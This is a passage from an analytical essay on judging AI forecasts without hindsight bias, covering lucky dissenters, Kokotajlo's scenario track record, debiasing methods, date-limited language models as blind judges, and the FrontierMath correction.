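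This may excuse the economists for predicting a sell-off that never came, but it doesn't explain why they overlooked the banks. By 2007 European banks had claims of $2.6 trillion on the American banking system, and American banks had claims of $1.6 trillion on European ones. Economists who studied trade balances had little reason to look at these sums, because America's trade deficit with the eurozone was modest. A banking crisis may well have been foreseeable, but the case for that has to rest on evidence about the banks, not on the warnings about China. An investor who acted on those warnings by betting against the dollar and American government bonds, and kept that bet through the crash, would have lost money, even though the economists seemed to have predicted the crisis.

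## Which dissenters are remembered and which are forgotten

Bezemer lists twelve people who predicted the 2008 crisis, but there is no matching list of people who predicted crises that never came. Without it, nobody can tell whether the twelve understood the economy unusually well or gave their usual warnings and happened to be right that year. If enough people make forecasts, somebody will have predicted almost any outcome. So a reviewer who finds a critic of Cotra's Bio Anchors report who expected faster progress still has to find out who else disagreed with the report, in which direction, and how their forecasts turned out.

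### How poor forecasters make the best calls

Imagine 1,000 forecasters who say each year whether a major break from trend is coming. Two hundred are alarmists, who predict a break in 40% of years regardless of the evidence. The other 800 are cautious, and when a break comes, only 3% of them have predicted it. In such a year, 80 alarmists and 24 cautious forecasters are right, so 77% of those who predicted the break were ignoring the evidence.

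A second success makes the problem worse. About 32 alarmists will call two breaks out of two, compared with fewer than one cautious forecaster, so 98% of the people with two famous successes are alarmists. To tell the groups apart, a reviewer has to look at the years when nothing happened. Suppose cautious forecasters raise a false alarm in 0.5% of calm years, and consider a decade with one break:

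| Record over the decade | Alarmists | Cautious forecasters | Share who are alarmists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the break, other years unknown | 80 | 24 | 77% |
| Called the break, three or more false alarms | 61 | Almost none | Almost 100% |
| Called the break, no false alarms | 0.8 | 23 | 3% |

A correct forecast can be a good or bad sign about the forecaster's judgment, depending on nine years of their other forecasts, which few people keep.

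Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, showed that something similar can happen even if every forecaster pays attention to the evidence. In their formal model, people who overreact to weak signals make more extreme predictions, so they are overrepresented among those who correctly predict an extreme event.

A simple version shows why. Let the outcome follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let each forecaster see a signal equal to the outcome plus random noise with variance v. The best forecast is

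signal × 1 / (1 + v)

because a high signal is partly luck. If v is 3, a careful forecaster predicts only a quarter of the signal, while one who overreacts takes the signal at face value. Now suppose the outcome is 2.5, which is extreme. The overreacting forecaster has a 61% chance of having predicted something above 2, and the careful one has less than a 0.1% chance. But over all outcomes, the overreacting forecaster's typical error is twice as large (1.73 against 0.87). Only about one in twelve of their predictions above 2 comes true.

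The result depends on the signals being weak. If v is 0.1, the careful forecaster has an 83% chance of predicting the same extreme outcome and the other has a 94% chance, so a correct forecast is very weak evidence of which kind of forecaster made it. This matters for Bio Anchors because the evidence on algorithmic progress was weak in 2020, while the evidence that training budgets could grow was fairly strong. A bold forecast about algorithms that came true is therefore more likely than one about budgets to reflect overreaction.

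Denrell and Fang report that the model fits data from two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey. The analyst with the most correct unusual calls in the survey had six, but that analyst's forecasts deviated from the outcomes by 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the people closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, but observers saw those with one or two big contrarian successes as the real sages.

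A reviewer on Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, objects that the survey data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and use a measure of accuracy the reviewer had never seen. There was no financial crash in those three years, which probably favoured people who stayed near the consensus. Percentage errors can also mislead when the quantity is small. Short-term American interest rates were near 1% in 2003, so a forecast of 1.5% would have been 50% off. And the gap between 41.5% and 17.4% describes a single analyst. The model gives a good reason to distrust a lone spectacular success, but these data can't establish how often that distrust is justified.

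### Sorting forecasts by what they predicted

Checking forecasts only after extreme events can make a deliberately exaggerated forecast look better than the best possible one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" one that always added 2.5 standard deviations to it. The extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the best forecast. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was 1.16 and the best forecast's was 1.35.

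Their analysis also suggests sorting forecasts by what they predicted instead of by what happened. A reviewer who starts from a surprising result and looks for people who expected it will keep finding people who make extreme forecasts. The reviewer can avoid this bias by starting with, for example, everyone who said in 2015 that AI would match humans within ten years, and then checking how many were right.

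Forecasters may also respond to how others judge them. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who will be evaluated only after a catastrophe have a reason to exaggerate its probability, since a false alarm does them no harm and a correct one benefits them greatly. They can also be punished severely for failing to warn. An Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015, but by then other seismologists had strong reason to prefer a false alarm to a missed earthquake.

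### The full set of AI dissenters

People who disagreed with Cotra's dates fall into more groups than the dispute over Bio Anchors suggests:

| Position | Documented cases | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Much later than Cotra | The XPT superforecasters, whose inputs moved her model's median to about 2090 | Probably far too late |
| Earlier, with a date that has passed | Moravec in 1988 (human-level AI by 2010); Yudkowsky in 1999 (2020) | Wrong |
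| Earlier, with a date still to come | Legg (late 2020s); Kokotajlo (about 2030) | Open |
| Earlier, with no date | Yudkowsky in 2021 | Probably right about the direction |
| Less confidence, with no direction | nostalgebraist | Right about the range |

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is the best case for remembering the early optimists. In an interview by Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo names Legg as one of the people who were most right, because in the 2000s he was already predicting that artificial general intelligence would arrive in the late 2020s. Legg's forecast is easy to find partly because he went on to co-found a famous company. Someone with the same view whose company failed would be much harder to find, and nobody seems to have counted how many such people there were.

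Forecasts that came due too early are easier to find if they came from famous people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026. Only one had come true, the Olympiad gold medal. The other four had all expected too much too soon:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI making radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
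- Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code by 2025

The 20% success rate is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme. It also treats a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. By Todd's count, most of company leaders' recent forecasts were only a little early.

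A sceptical forecast that AI won't do something before 2040 can be proved wrong at any time but can't be proved right until 2040, whereas a forecast that AI will do it by 2025 is settled by the end of that year. Until 2040, any list of settled forecasts will include sceptics' failures on questions like this but none of their successes. Some respectable sceptical views can't yet be proved right for this reason. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard for a 2024 essay of that name, lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as expecting human-level AI in about a decade, and a survey of 2,778 researchers as giving it a 50% chance by 2040.

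Kokotajlo accepts that some people were too optimistic, including Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he calls them a very clear minority compared with the many who dismissed human-level AI as science fiction for years. He is probably right about the last decade, though he is giving an impression rather than a count. The 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute is one of the few cases with a complete count. Only one of its eight estimates has proved too early, while five fell in the 2030s and are still plausible. If others in the field had similar views, more of the early forecasts remain plausible than have failed.

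The answer changes if the count starts earlier. Suppose transformative AI arrives before 2030, and compare two people who made a forecast at the start of every decade from the 1960s. An optimist gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade each time, and a sceptic gave it 10%. After seven decades, the optimist's total log score is −7 bits and the sceptic's is

6 × log₂(0.9) + log₂(0.1) = −4.2 bits

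so the sceptic wins by 2.8 bits even though AI arrived. If the count starts in 2010, the optimist wins by 1.5 bits. Collier says much the same about the Industrial Revolution. At almost any moment in history, it would have been correct to predict that you weren't about to live through one.

Which dissenters people remember depends on how AI last surprised them. Writers cited Moravec as a warning against optimism when AI was disappointing, and they cite people like Legg as a warning against caution now that it is moving fast. A reviewer needs to consider both kinds of dissenter, whether the missed forecast was too optimistic or too cautious.

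### Kokotajlo's next forecasts

If a dissenter who proved right was just lucky, their next forecasts should be no more accurate than other people's. We can test this with Kokotajlo's forecasts, because he published two detailed scenarios four years apart.

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026, with each building on the one before. He expected reality to diverge from it quickly, and challenged anyone who later held this against him to show an equally detailed and more accurate forecast that they had written in 2021. That is a good standard for judging criticism made in hindsight, since few critics had made a comparable forecast.

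*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) extracted 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them:

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Three predictions impressed the grader most: that revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup training costs within about a year, that models would not get substantially bigger in 2024, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Collier objects to the second, since companies did train some bigger models that year. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so another grader could easily have put several predictions in a different column.

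Some of the misses were large. Kokotajlo predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that excitement about AI would fade. Neither happened. He also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate political territories. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this overall, though he is uncertain how much hidden influence there is. The grader thought his technical predictions were generally better than his predictions about society.

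Kokotajlo also underestimated the pace of algorithmic progress, the input at the centre of the Bio Anchors dispute. His essay, one of the most celebrated AI forecasts of the period, mostly borrowed Cotra's cost forecasts but assumed progress about 50% faster. It predicted that better algorithms would cut the computation needed for pretraining tenfold between 2020 and 2025. Measured in orders of magnitude, that was only about a quarter of the way from Cotra's figure to the realised one. His success on other predictions therefore doesn't show that the pace of algorithmic progress was foreseeable.

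Public accounts have simplified Kokotajlo's forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said "He got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions, such as American chip export controls, which he had predicted for 2024 but which came in 2022. Alexander, who wrote the post, had a stake in this because he co-wrote the new scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) cites "previous forecasting successes" as one basis for the work. Citing them is fair, but readers need to see the 16 predictions that were not fully right as well as the 19 that were.

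*AI 2027* was harder to write than the 2021 essay. Kokotajlo told Collier that the essay had covered the path from models that predict text to models that act as agents, while the new scenario goes on to AI automating AI research and improving itself. He thought the effect of his earlier success on her confidence in the new scenario should be "not zero" but "not infinite either".

### AI 2027 and its changing grades

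The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The project is Kokotajlo's organisation, so this was a self-assessment, but it published its predictions and grades in a spreadsheet. The figure depends on how the grades are combined. Averaging the categories gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. The individual predictions gave higher figures because seven of the 15 concerned computation, and those scored well.

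The scenario was about right on OpenAI's annualised revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. Progress in the length of coding task that AI can complete was 66% of the pace shown in the scenario's published graph. That graph contained an error, and progress was 104% of the pace the underlying model implied. The 66% figure is the better one for judging the forecasters' record, because the graph was the forecast readers saw.

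In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the figure that Todd later relied on. Progress had probably sped up, but the comparison had also changed, because they removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computation. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it makes the result less useful as a track record, because the SWE-bench miss no longer counts. The update did report other failures. The largest was the prediction of how prominent AI would become in public opinion, and China had also not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

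Outside graders face the same choice about what to count. The *AI 2027 Tracker* lists 53 predictions from the scenario and classes 27 of them, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Another 13 are "emerging" and nine are not yet testable. Excluding those 22 raises the success rate to 27 out of 31, or 87%. Both percentages are correct, but quoting only one can make the scenario look mediocre or superb.

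When they published the scenario, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their medians were somewhat later. During 2025 they moved their estimates later. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027.

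The latest change was the largest. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

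On this question, the 2025 scenario was closer than the August model, which the same authors made 16 months later with much more data. Both forecasts belong in the record, because a reviewer who picked only the scenario would call the authors prescient, while one who picked only the August model would say that the acceleration surprised them.

The new forecast could also be too early. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are updating too quickly. METR's report is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show that an AI excellent at that research would soon surpass experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect. If Tadepalli is right, the forecast could be correct about automated research in 2027 and still be years early about its consequences.

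So far, though, Kokotajlo has done better than the luck explanation predicts. His second scenario has been among the most accurate forecasts of its period, even though progress has been 65% as fast as it predicted. Both scenarios cover years of rapid progress, so a lasting tendency to expect fast progress would have helped him both times. But he doesn't look much like one of Denrell and Fang's overreacting forecasters. The grader of the 2021 essay thought it underestimated AI's capabilities, and the essay correctly predicted that AI would not visibly accelerate world GDP.

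### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The XPT allows a broader test, because the same people answered both questions that resolved within three years and questions about catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their views on long-run risks. The more accurate forecasters were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried than the others. The correlations between accuracy and views on long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

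Skill may still matter to long-run judgment, because thirty-eight questions measure it only crudely. If measured accuracy correlates at 0.5 with real skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear as only 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero. But the XPT's short-run scores give no reason to believe either the optimists or the pessimists about 2100.

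A better test will come in 2030, the deadline for a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. On a logarithmic score, the experts will gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters if he does and lose about 0.1 if he doesn't. Either result would test their views on the arrival of AI more than their views on its dangers.

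### How many successes are enough

Luck becomes a poor explanation when someone is repeatedly right about specific things, and for the reasons they gave. How many successes this takes depends on how many people were guessing and how hard the predictions were.

Suppose that 10 forecasters out of 1,000 have real insight into AI. They get 60% of difficult, specific predictions right, while the other 990 get 20% right. Each success then triples the odds that a forecaster is one of the ten, and each failure halves them:

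| Unbroken successes | Chance that the forecaster has real insight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 6 | 88% |
| 7 | 96% |

On these assumptions, about six independent successes would be persuasive, and it would take more successes to offset each failure. With six successes and two failures, the chance falls to 65%. A correct prediction counts for more than one success if ordinary forecasters almost never get it right, and for almost nothing if it was already common knowledge.

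It is hard to judge which predictions are independent. Many of Kokotajlo's 19 correct predictions follow from the idea that companies would enlarge language models and turn them into chatbots and then agents, so they shouldn't count as 19 separate successes. Grouped by cause, the predictions give perhaps five successes: paid chatbots, revenue, the size of training runs, models that work longer before answering, and the chip dispute with China. They also give about four failures: propaganda, chip supply, fading excitement, and the idea that agents would come from training language models to play games. Five successes and four failures multiply the odds by about 15. Someone who started at 1% should now be at 13%, and someone who started at 10%, perhaps because Kokotajlo already worked in the field, should be at 63%. That is a good reason to read his next forecast carefully, but not to adopt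 its dates.

One of those successes also affects the verdict on Bio Anchors. The essay predicted that by 2025 the excitement would have shifted from making models bigger to having them run longer before answering. OpenAI released o1, which works this way, in September 2024. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had reasoned from existing technology to the obvious next step, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. Because his essay was published three years before o1, it is evidence that someone could foresee the direction of the change, which strengthens the case that Cotra's model should have left room for it. It doesn't show that she should have predicted the jump, since it came a year after her report and didn't estimate how much the change would speed up progress.

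## How to run a review that resists hindsight

Anyone who reads Kokotajlo's 2021 essay today knows that reasoning models arrived three years later, so the passage that predicted them stands out more than the passages about chip supply and propaganda. Psychologists have looked for ways to weaken this effect since the 1970s and have found a few that help somewhat.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. *I knew it all along* reports that participants in a 1977 study by Fischhoff showed the bias even though they knew about it and had been told to avoid it. Expertise isn't dependable protection either. Roese and Vohs report in *Hindsight Bias* that a 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but a larger one in 2004, with a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and bias. Committees don't solve the problem,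 since groups show at least as much hindsight bias as individuals.

Explaining how things could have turned out differently has the best record of reducing hindsight bias. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested this in 1977, in the experiment on scientific results that Chen and colleagues later repeated. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), explaining how a study could have come out the opposite way narrowed the gap between people who knew the result and people who didn't, but didn't close it. In a 1988 study, clinicians read a patient's symptoms, several candidate diagnoses and the correct diagnosis. Those who gave a reason for each candidate showed less bias than those who didn't, but they still showed some.

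Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and a colleague (2002) also used the war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who listed two thoughts about an alternative ending judged it more likely, while people who had to list ten judged it less likely. Participants seem to have taken the difficulty of producing ten thoughts as a sign that the ending was far-fetched. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three.

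They also say that imagining a different outcome tends to reduce the bias, but imagining what someone should have done can increase it, because it supplies a satisfying cause. In a review of Bio Anchors, saying "If Cotra had run a sensitivity analysis, she would have seen it" makes the miss look more avoidable. It is safer to ask how algorithmic progress could have slowed after 2020, for example because image recognition had been unusually easy to optimise.

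Munnich and colleagues may have seen this method work by accident. In two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, everyone had to explain an alternative result for each of four studies, whether or not they knew the real one. Knowing the real result then made little difference to how likely people thought a result was to recur, and only one of eight comparisons reached significance. The researchers suspect that the explaining removed the bias, but every group did that task, so these materials may instead have produced little bias to begin with.

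Courtroom studies are more discouraging. In many countries, courts may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people to consider whether a city should pay for flood precautions. Three-quarters of those who considered the question in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that a flood had followed said the city was negligent not to take the precautions, and an instruction designed to counter hindsight made no significant difference. Blank, Musch and Pohl, in an overview also called *Hindsight Bias*, conclude that reducing the bias substantially usually takes great effort. Controlling what reviewers see, and in what order, is probably more effective than asking them to think differently.

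### Reviewers who do not know the result

In an outcome-blind review, the reviewer sees the forecast and the evidence available when it was made, but not the outcome, and judges what probabilities that evidence supported. If blind reviewers give the eventual outcome 10% and informed reviewers give it 30%, the difference shows how much knowing the result affected the informed group's view.

For famous AI events, it is hard to find reviewers who don't know the outcome. Nearly everyone competent to judge a 2020 forecast about language models has heard of ChatGPT. An organiser can remove names and relabel the quantities, but a specialist may still recognise the forecast, and a plausible guess about the outcome can bias people about as much as knowing it. The request for a review is also a clue, because people seldom investigate forecasts that came true. An organiser can remove that clue by mixing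 successful forecasts in with the failures.

Blinding is easier for obscure inputs. A statistician who doesn't follow AI could look at the six data points behind Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress, labelled only as the falling cost of some industrial process, and say how wide a range they support. But without knowing what the data measured, the statistician couldn't point out that a study with a fixed set of training images misses the gains from better data.

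When a forecast comes out, an independent reader can write down what range the evidence supports and which misses would be forgivable. Because the outcome is still unknown, nobody could later accuse that reader of hindsight. This might take only an afternoon, but it doesn't help with forecasts already made.

### Language models as blind judges

A language model trained only on text from before 2020 has no information about later events. It is easier to tell a current model to ignore everything after a certain date, but *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that neither this instruction nor hiding the names involved is sure to remove contamination from later knowledge.

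To test whether a model is recalling outcomes rather than forecasting them, a researcher can first give it only a name and a date, such as a company and a quarter, and ask whether the outcome went up or down, allowing "unknown" as an answer. This measures how well the model recalls the result. If its forecasts are more accurate exactly where its recall is strong, some of the apparent foresight is memory. The researcher then repeats the test on outcomes from after the training data ends, where the pattern should disappear.

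*Fake Date Tests* (2026) uses a different test of whether a model obeys a limit on the information it may use. The prompt sets a cutoff date for that information and describes the state of the economy. The researcher then shifts the supposed date of the forecast and the date being forecast by the same amount, and changes nothing else. A model that used only the permitted information would give the same forecast each time.

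A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date doesn't need to be told to ignore later events. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. How well the models predict text from different dates shows a clear reversal at each cutoff, as expected if no later text leaked into training. When asked about Claude Code, a programming tool released in 2025, the model trained on data from before 2024 invented a wrong answer. This suggests that later information didn't leak in, but also that a model used as a judge needs to be checked for invented claims. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) offers dated models that people can question in ordinary conversation, with weights that anyone can download.

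Most evidence on how much leakage matters comes from finance. *DatedGPT* found that later information gave financial forecasts an advantage more than ten times its standard error. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found only a modest effect when its models predicted share returns from news, and stressed that the size depends on the model and the task. These results needn't conflict, because a modest effect can still be many times its standard error. Leakage would probably be worse in a review of AI forecasts, since far more text discusses the release of ChatGPT than any one company's share price on a given day.

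The main weakness of these judges is their limited ability. The *DatedGPT* models have 1.3 billion parameters, less than 1% of GPT-3's 175 billion, and could hardly follow the argument of Cotra's report. According to He and colleagues, what their models achieve is a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. Likewise, in a review, if a weak but well-calibrated model assigns an outcome a high probability based on the old evidence, the outcome was probably foreseeable, but if it doesn't, the model may just be weak. Models trained on the text of 2019 also learn the opinions of 2019, so they could repeat a consensus that the evidence didn't justify.

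For recent forecasts, a capable commercial model with an early cutoff may be more useful. For example, a model whose training data ended in mid-2024 could judge a forecast from December 2024. Companies often keep adjusting models after the main training, so the reviewer should run the recall test first.

### The procedure

A review that has to use informed people can still limit the damage by fixing the order of the work.

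| Step | Distortion it guards against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the question and the outcome measure | Picking the definition that suits the verdict | The measure itself turns out to be faulty |
| Collect documents dated before the outcome | Later accounts that leave out the uncertainty | The reviewer searches only for terms that became important later |
| Write the criteria for each verdict before reading any dissent | Shifting the standard to fit an impressive critic | The reviewer already knows the famous critics |
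| List dissent in every direction | Survivorship | Private and forgotten dissent stays missing |
| Judge the centre and the width separately | Excusing a narrow range because nobody could have named the cause | The forecaster gave no range |
| Review successful forecasts in the same way | Outcome bias | The reviewer is gentler with success |
| State the verdict as a probability | False certainty in close cases | No later event will show whether the number was right |

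Before judging the centre and the width, the reviewer should write two short accounts of how the outcome could have been different, using evidence from the time. If several people take part, each should record a judgment before they confer. It also helps if one person assembles the documents and removes whatever came later, and another judges them.

The final probability that a miss was foreseeable can't be given a log score, because nothing will ever settle whether it was. But it can help reviewers find the source of a disagreement. If one says 60% and another says 90%, they can look for the document that explains the difference, which is difficult if both have only written "foreseeable".

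### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

FrontierMath is a good test of the procedure because it has dated forecasts and numerical results. Epoch AI built it from hundreds of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in mid-2025, contains research-level problems.

The surveyed median for the end of 2025 was 40%, very close to the result of 40.7%. In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% in September 2026. On Tier 4, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

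The test changed in between, which complicates the outcome measure. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 problems corrected and five removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4.

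| System | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best in July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The middle rows come from three Epoch AI newsletters, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the June score comes from a fourth, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The correction accounts for part of the jump between GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the same model, GPT-5.5, scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one.

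The correction affects every verdict on Tiers 1–3 as well. The 128 faulty problems made up 43% of the original 300. If none of them could earn a mark, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57%. That is a rough minimum for the ceiling, since models could probably still get some of the faulty problems "right". On this assumption:

- The best score at the end of 2025, 40.7%, was about 71% of what anyone could have achieved.
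- Todd's forecast of 32% was equivalent to about 56% on a sound test.
- A score of 94% on the corrected test corresponds to about 54% on the original.

Todd's forecast of 32% was too low on both the original test and the repaired version. Models had passed 32% on the original by the end of 2025, a year before his deadline, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on it. But comparing his forecast with the 94% scored on the repaired version makes the error roughly three times as large, because it counts the repair of the test as progress in AI.

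Another possible flaw is that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to the problems and most of the solutions. If its models had memorised those solutions, they should do worse on problems whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42% on the withheld problems and 52% on the rest, but in Tier 4 it did better on the withheld problems, scoring 55% compared with 25% on the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so memorised answers probably don't explain the rise.

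### What the evidence supported in August 2025

Suppose the reviewer is judging whether a score of 50% or more on the original Tiers 1–3 by the end of 2026 was foreseeable. Before looking at dissent, the reviewer decides to call the result foreseeable if forecasters should have given it at least a 20% chance.

The best score in November 2024 was 2%. OpenAI announced its o3 model the next month with a score of about 24%, though Epoch AI later measured 18.7%. GPT-5 scored 25% in August 2025. Three simple extrapolations over the remaining 16 months give very different answers:

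- A straight line through o3's 18.7% and GPT-5's 25% reaches 38%.
- The same two scores as odds (the share solved divided by the share unsolved) rise from 0.23 to 0.33 in eight months. Two more such periods give odds of 0.70, or 41%.
- Counting from the 2% in November 2024, the odds rose 16-fold in nine months. At that rate the score reaches 98%.

Todd's 32% was below all three and no higher than a score OpenAI had already reported for o3-mini in early 2025. There was some reason to discount that score, because Epoch AI's own test of the model produced a lower one, as *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses.

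A reviewer should now explain how progress could have stalled. o3's leap may have been a one-off, since it came within two months of the test's release and the next eight months added only about six points. Or the remaining problems may have been out of reach. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) later found some support for this second explanation by running GPT-5 on the test 32 times. A single run solved 29% of the problems, and 46% were solved in at least one of the 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the last. Pooling every model's runs brought the total to 57%.

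That 57% equals the rough ceiling set by the faulty problems, which is partly coincidence but suggests that the models were limited by the number of sound problems as well as by their ability. Epoch AI couldn't easily have known this in October 2025. It had originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, knew of uncorrected errors in 2%, and used 10% as a cautious figure.

### The forecasts that were higher

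Dissent came from both directions:

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, around the end of 2024 | Median of 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI researcher, May 2025 | Clearly above 50% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Most LEAP forecasters, 2025 | Below Todd's 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2025 | 70% in the first half of 2026 | 50% on the original test, 87% on the corrected one |
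| Cotra, January 2026 | About 80–85% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argued for caution but gave no number. Its author had seen models go in circles on competition problems for 14- and 15-year-olds, but conceded that OpenAI's better methods might weaken the argument. Digital Applied quotes Epoch AI's Greg Burnham predicting that FrontierMath would probably saturate within two years, but doesn't say when he made the prediction, so it can't count.

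Only the survey and the researcher's forecast came before Todd's, and both predicted that higher scores would arrive a year before his deadline. Epoch AI extrapolated its 70% from much the same results shortly afterwards. Cotra had five more months of data, so her forecast is little evidence of what was foreseeable in August 2025.

The researcher had called even 75% "not unreasonable", and later named two mistakes: reading too much into o3 and assuming that the difficulty tiers reflected what models could do. That review came out before anyone knew about the faulty problems. If models were solving about 71% of the sound ones, the forecast was much better than the researcher thought, and the self-criticism was too harsh.

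The survey's nearly perfect overall figure came from combining two groups with different evidence. People who answered before o3's announcement had a median about 30% below the result, and those who answered afterwards had one about 10% above it. The figure also matched a score that faulty problems had held down. The respondents' ranges are better evidence of skill. Of the 132 valid 80% ranges, 76.5% contained the result, which is close to the ideal 80%. On the revenue question, only 57.7% of the ranges did.

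### Verdicts on FrontierMath

These probabilities seem reasonable on the evidence above:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Todd's central figure was too low for the evidence of August 2025 | 85% |
| His range should have included 50% on the original test | 90% |
| A score of 50% or more on the original test was foreseeable in August 2025 | 80% |
| A Tier 4 score of 90% or more by the end of 2026 was foreseeable in August 2025 | 20% |

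The third verdict also holds after correcting for hindsight. If a reviewer thinks a result of 50% or more should have been given an even chance, dividing those odds by the largest ratio Fischhoff observed still gives a probability of 22%, just above the threshold. Todd's miss was therefore most likely a modeling error, although he describes his LEAP forecasts as rushed, and most of the panel did worse.

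Tier 4, by contrast, had hardly any trend to extend in August 2025, because models had solved only two or three of its problems. None of the dated forecasts above gave a score of 90% a substantial chance.

By May 2026, forecasters had much more evidence. In a copy of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* from that month, traders betting play money gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. Their median was about 68%. One trader noted that the best models had solved 42% of the problems. Once Epoch AI had announced that about a third of the problems were faulty, anyone could have worked out that the models might have solved over 60% of the sound ones. Under the market's rules, a corrected version of similar difficulty would count. The 4% was probably a foreseeable mistake for people who traded after the announcement, but more excusable for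 those who traded earlier.

### What forecasters can record in advance

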